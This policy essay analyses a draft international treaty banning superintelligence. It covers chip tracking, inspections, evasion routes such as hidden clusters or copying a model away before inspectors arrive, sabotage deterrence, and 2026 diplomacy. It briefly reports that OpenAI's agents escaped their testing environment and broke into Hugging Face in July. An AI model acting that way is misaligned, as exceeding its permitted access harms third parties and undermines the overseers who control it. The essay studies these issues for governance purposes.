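Software is easy to hide, so the plan relies on finding the chips that run it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains why this is feasible for new chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. They would also need access to China's own growing chip industry.

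Existing chips are harder to find. Governments would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a monitored facility. At a realistic level of efficiency, an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A cluster of *n* chips therefore reaches a limit of *C* FLOP in about

*C* / (*n* × 10<sup>15</sup>) seconds.

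The table applies this to the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and shows when Barnett and colleagues expect governments to have found all clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the ban | Found by | What could reveal it to another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, informants |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
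| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections and informants; satellites sometimes |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections and informants |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records and informants; inspections sometimes |

Large data centres are easy to spot because their power lines and waste heat show up in satellite images. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that none have been converted into data centres. Barnett and colleagues aren't sure how easily inspectors could find 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest.

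Barnett and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about 12 days if they were all in one building. A state would find it safer to scatter the chips across a hundred sites, but current methods make it hard to train one model efficiently over long distances. The draft bans research into long-distance training because a breakthrough would make many small clusters as dangerous as one large one.

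Inspectors also have to check what declared chips are doing. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a trained model. If inspectors allow only slow cables, the owner can keep running existing models but can't easily train new ones. Inspectors could also install cameras and power meters, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

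Military and intelligence data centres are the weakest point. The draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to them, because no government would accept the treaty otherwise. A government would also be most likely to run a secret project there.

### Better algorithms and models that already exist

A compute cap and the limit on unmonitored chips both weaken as training methods improve. Barnett and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could in three years do work that takes 432 today. At Epoch AI's central estimate, a factor of ten each year, they could do work that takes 16,000 today.

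The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper training and better AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects come close to restricted research. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods in the code, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

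Monitoring researchers could work against large teams. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred people may be essential to frontier work. If many of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city, a foreign intelligence service would probably notice. It would be much less likely to notice three people developing a new approach on ordinary computers. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, too many for any government to interview.

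AI could also do the research itself. When Barnett and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it wasn't obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. OpenAI now sells a model that it rates "High" for self-improvement. A country could obey every training limit while running thousands of copies of such a model in a monitored data centre to search for better algorithms. Inspectors who could only distinguish training from ordinary use would not detect this research.

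Barnett and colleagues anticipated this and warned that a later agreement would need more invasive controls on how people use AI. Their text now needs those controls. Inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on, including private work by companies and perhaps governments, and that access is much harder to negotiate than access to a power meter.

### Lessons from chemical and nuclear inspections

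The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can block the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it.

Barnett and colleagues borrow the idea but reverse the voting rule. Their draft requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Under a rule closer to the convention's, an inspection would go ahead unless both objected.

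Even a strong right to inspect does little if no state uses it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request amounts to an accusation, and a state that makes one and finds nothing is embarrassed and may have exposed its spies. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by allowing each side up to 18 routine inspections a year. The draft on AI caps challenge inspections at 20 per country each year. It would be better to set a minimum as well, so that a visit didn't imply suspicion.

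Nuclear safeguards show why inspectors need access to more than the sites a government declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the site the inspectors visited. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

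Nuclear inspectors can find traces of uranium even after a site has been cleared. In 2008 they found uranium particles at a site in Syria where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor the year before, although Syria had removed the ruins. The owner of a forbidden AI model can copy it to another country and delete the original without leaving a trace, well within the 24 hours that the draft allows before inspectors enter. Searching every vehicle that leaves the site would not catch a file sent by cable. Hidden chips are much harder to remove, so it makes sense that the draft treats an undeclared cluster as a violation whatever its owner used it for.

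A secret project also needs people, and some of them may talk. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme after joining it. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. The draft would offer asylum to informants and their families. But the more AI agents can do, the fewer people a secret project needs, so this safeguard will probably weaken.

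### From sanctions to air strikes

If a state broke the agreement, the others would normally begin with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, or in an emergency, any member could sabotage the offending AI project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would need credible evidence but not prior approval. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat had ended. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

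Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules, but that promise is hard to rely on. A nuclear-armed country might treat the bombing of its data centres as the start of a war, even if it had promised not to retaliate. The article also permits attacks on states that never joined or have since left, and the promise would not bind them. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack. Many lawyers would not extend it to a computer program that might become dangerous later.

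The council also decides by consensus, so it could never find the United States or China in violation without that country's own vote. If one of them cheated, the other could only act alone or threaten to.

Sabotage may also gain little time. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Chips would take a long time to replace, especially if other countries refused to sell new ones. But an attack on a data centre achieves very little if the owner has already copied the model elsewhere.

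### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which no state tries to dominate the others through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb them.

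Hendrycks and colleagues argue that something like this situation already exists, since a major power would act to stop a rival from gaining permanent control over it. They want governments to make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

Deterrence of this kind needs a red line that both sides can see. The state under threat has to know what to avoid, and the state making the threat has to notice a crossing in time to respond. If the threatening state attacks too early, it starts a conflict over an ordinary data centre, but if it waits too long, its rival's AI may be good enough to defeat the sabotage. A training run for a dangerous system can look exactly like one for a better chatbot, so a crossing is harder to recognise than in nuclear deterrence, where a missile attack is hard to mistake for anything else.

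For Hendrycks and colleagues, the clearest candidate for the red line is AI doing AI research entirely by itself. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could detect this in advance. States can count data centres by satellite, but the decisive advance might be a new algorithm known only inside the company that developed it.

METR's review of Anthropic supports him, since even with the company's cooperation METR couldn't determine how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to reach a firmer conclusion with less access, and then decide whether to bomb a target based on it.

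A defender of the proposal could answer that spies don't need such exact figures. They can recruit employees and break into company networks, and Cold War governments deterred each other despite considerable ambiguity. Uncertainty about where the line is might even make a cautious government stay further from it. But companies automate their research gradually, like Schelling's child wading into the water. No single step would seem worth a war, and a government that regarded its companies' research as normal wouldn't think it was approaching a line.

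Deterrence would work better with a limit on chips like the one in MIRI's draft, because a satellite can photograph an undeclared data centre with 10,000 chips and a diplomat can show the picture to other governments. The threat of sabotage would in turn give the United States and China a reason to respect an agreement whose council could never rule against them.

### The speed of the Montreal Protocol

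States can act quickly when they want to. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989. The first version required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. After new evidence, members tightened it in 1990 and 1992, requiring those countries to stop nearly all production of the chemicals by 1996.

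The protocol could change so fast partly because a large majority of members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already listed, and the decision binds all members. This is a better model for AI than a council in which either of two rivals can block a change. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. MIRI's draft uses the same incentive, since members could sell advanced AI chips only to each other.

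But even this pace would be slow for AI. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow more than 200-fold in 28 months. The Global Call gave governments only about 15 months to agree.

Ozone was also an easier problem. Chemical companies could develop substitutes and make money from them, so the ban cost the public little. A government that expects superintelligence to win wars and cure diseases will not see anything else as a substitute. A few factories breaking the ozone rules could only slow the ozone layer's recovery. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably limited the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it to do so. People regard that treaty as a success despite those four cases, but if Barnett and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a treaty banning it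 would have to prevent every case.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline at the end of the month. They have talked about red lines a lot this year, but mostly in meetings with no power to set any.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The policy institute IISD reports that Secretary-General Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. But the themes CADE highlights from the official summary mainly concern access to AI, human rights and cooperation. That is understandable, since most of the countries there have no frontier developer to restrain. The next dialogue is in May 2027.

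On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the countries where AI companies work, and those that supply them, to agree on international red lines. He described AI that escapes its testing environment as "too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). By that standard, OpenAI's agents had already crossed the line in July. Türk was right to include the suppliers. The Netherlands has no company as large as OpenAI, but nobody can make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines.

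Two weeks later, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeals but asked for practical measures, including a halt to recursive self-improvement. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*).

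On 22 September Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and urged the two powers to begin a dialogue like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Trump told the same assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. "We will only encourage super intelligence," he said, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. His rejection of international control covers the systems that MIRI's draft would ban, although by "super intelligence" he meant AI in general and wasn't announcing a plan to build those systems. He also promised to keep watch through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

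The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

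### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have made some progress. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Trump set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The events of July show how useful such a channel could be. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing could have spent those days believing that the American government had attacked it. A quick message from Washington might have prevented a dangerous response.

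But the governments have published few details about the planned channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 10 November without saying whether it was working yet. The governments also haven't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to report.

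Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the closest the two countries have come to a red line on AI, and it goes further than their 2024 understanding that people must control nuclear weapons. But nobody has said what makes an operation "major" or how either side would check that the other is complying.

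The agreement also restricts only how armies use AI and leaves companies free to build whatever they like. Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

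MIRI's draft includes a possible path towards a treaty, which gives a rough idea of how far the United States and China have got. In the first stage, the two countries would jointly renounce certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they would open secure channels and warn each other before large training runs. They would not negotiate limits on training or test ways to verify them until the third. Trump and Xi have agreed to parts of the first two stages but haven't begun the third.

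States will have more chances to agree. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to push for international AI standards, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. Guterres has made a new appeal for governments to develop a framework by late 2027.

### Why rivals might agree, and why they might not

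The best reason to agree is that an AI system nobody controls would threaten the country that built it as much as its rivals. Bessent made a milder version of this argument when he said the new US-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also insisted that the two countries would keep competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles.

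How strong this reason seems depends on whether a government expects to win. Suppose winning the race is worth *V* to a country and losing it costs the same amount. A catastrophe, which has a chance *p* of happening, costs *L*. If there is no catastrophe, the country wins with probability *w*. It does better under an agreement that both sides keep when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (2*w* − 1) × *V*.

In an even race, *w* is one half and the right-hand side is zero, so any risk of catastrophe justifies an agreement. If the country is instead 80% sure of winning and thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as losing, it should agree only if the risk is above about 11%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the ordinary benefits of AI that both countries would give up. But they illustrate why the country in front is usually more reluctant, and why a leader who thinks the danger is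 imaginary won't agree at all.

Trump holds both views. He told the UN that the people who warn about AI are the same ones who exaggerated climate change. After the September summit, he said that the United States led by a year or more and that China wanted to stop American progress because of it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He is right that the United States would lose more under an equal cap. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their draft gives up the American lead, and they consider the sacrifice worthwhile.

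China has more to gain from a common limit because it is behind and the draft would make it easier to buy chips, since sales between members would normally be approved. That would be a real concession from Washington, which tightened its controls on advanced chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a summit where the two leaders were warm towards each other but announced no major breakthrough, and Beijing threatened countermeasures over the chips. But China would have to admit American inspectors to its data centres and let them interview its researchers, which might be as hard for Beijing as giving up the lead would be for Washington.

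Export controls therefore work against a treaty. They help preserve the American lead, and a large lead makes an agreement less attractive to the United States. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for inspectors to monitor than a supply chain that runs through TSMC. The United States may be more willing to sign once its lead has nearly gone, but by then there will be more chips to find and more capable models already running on them.
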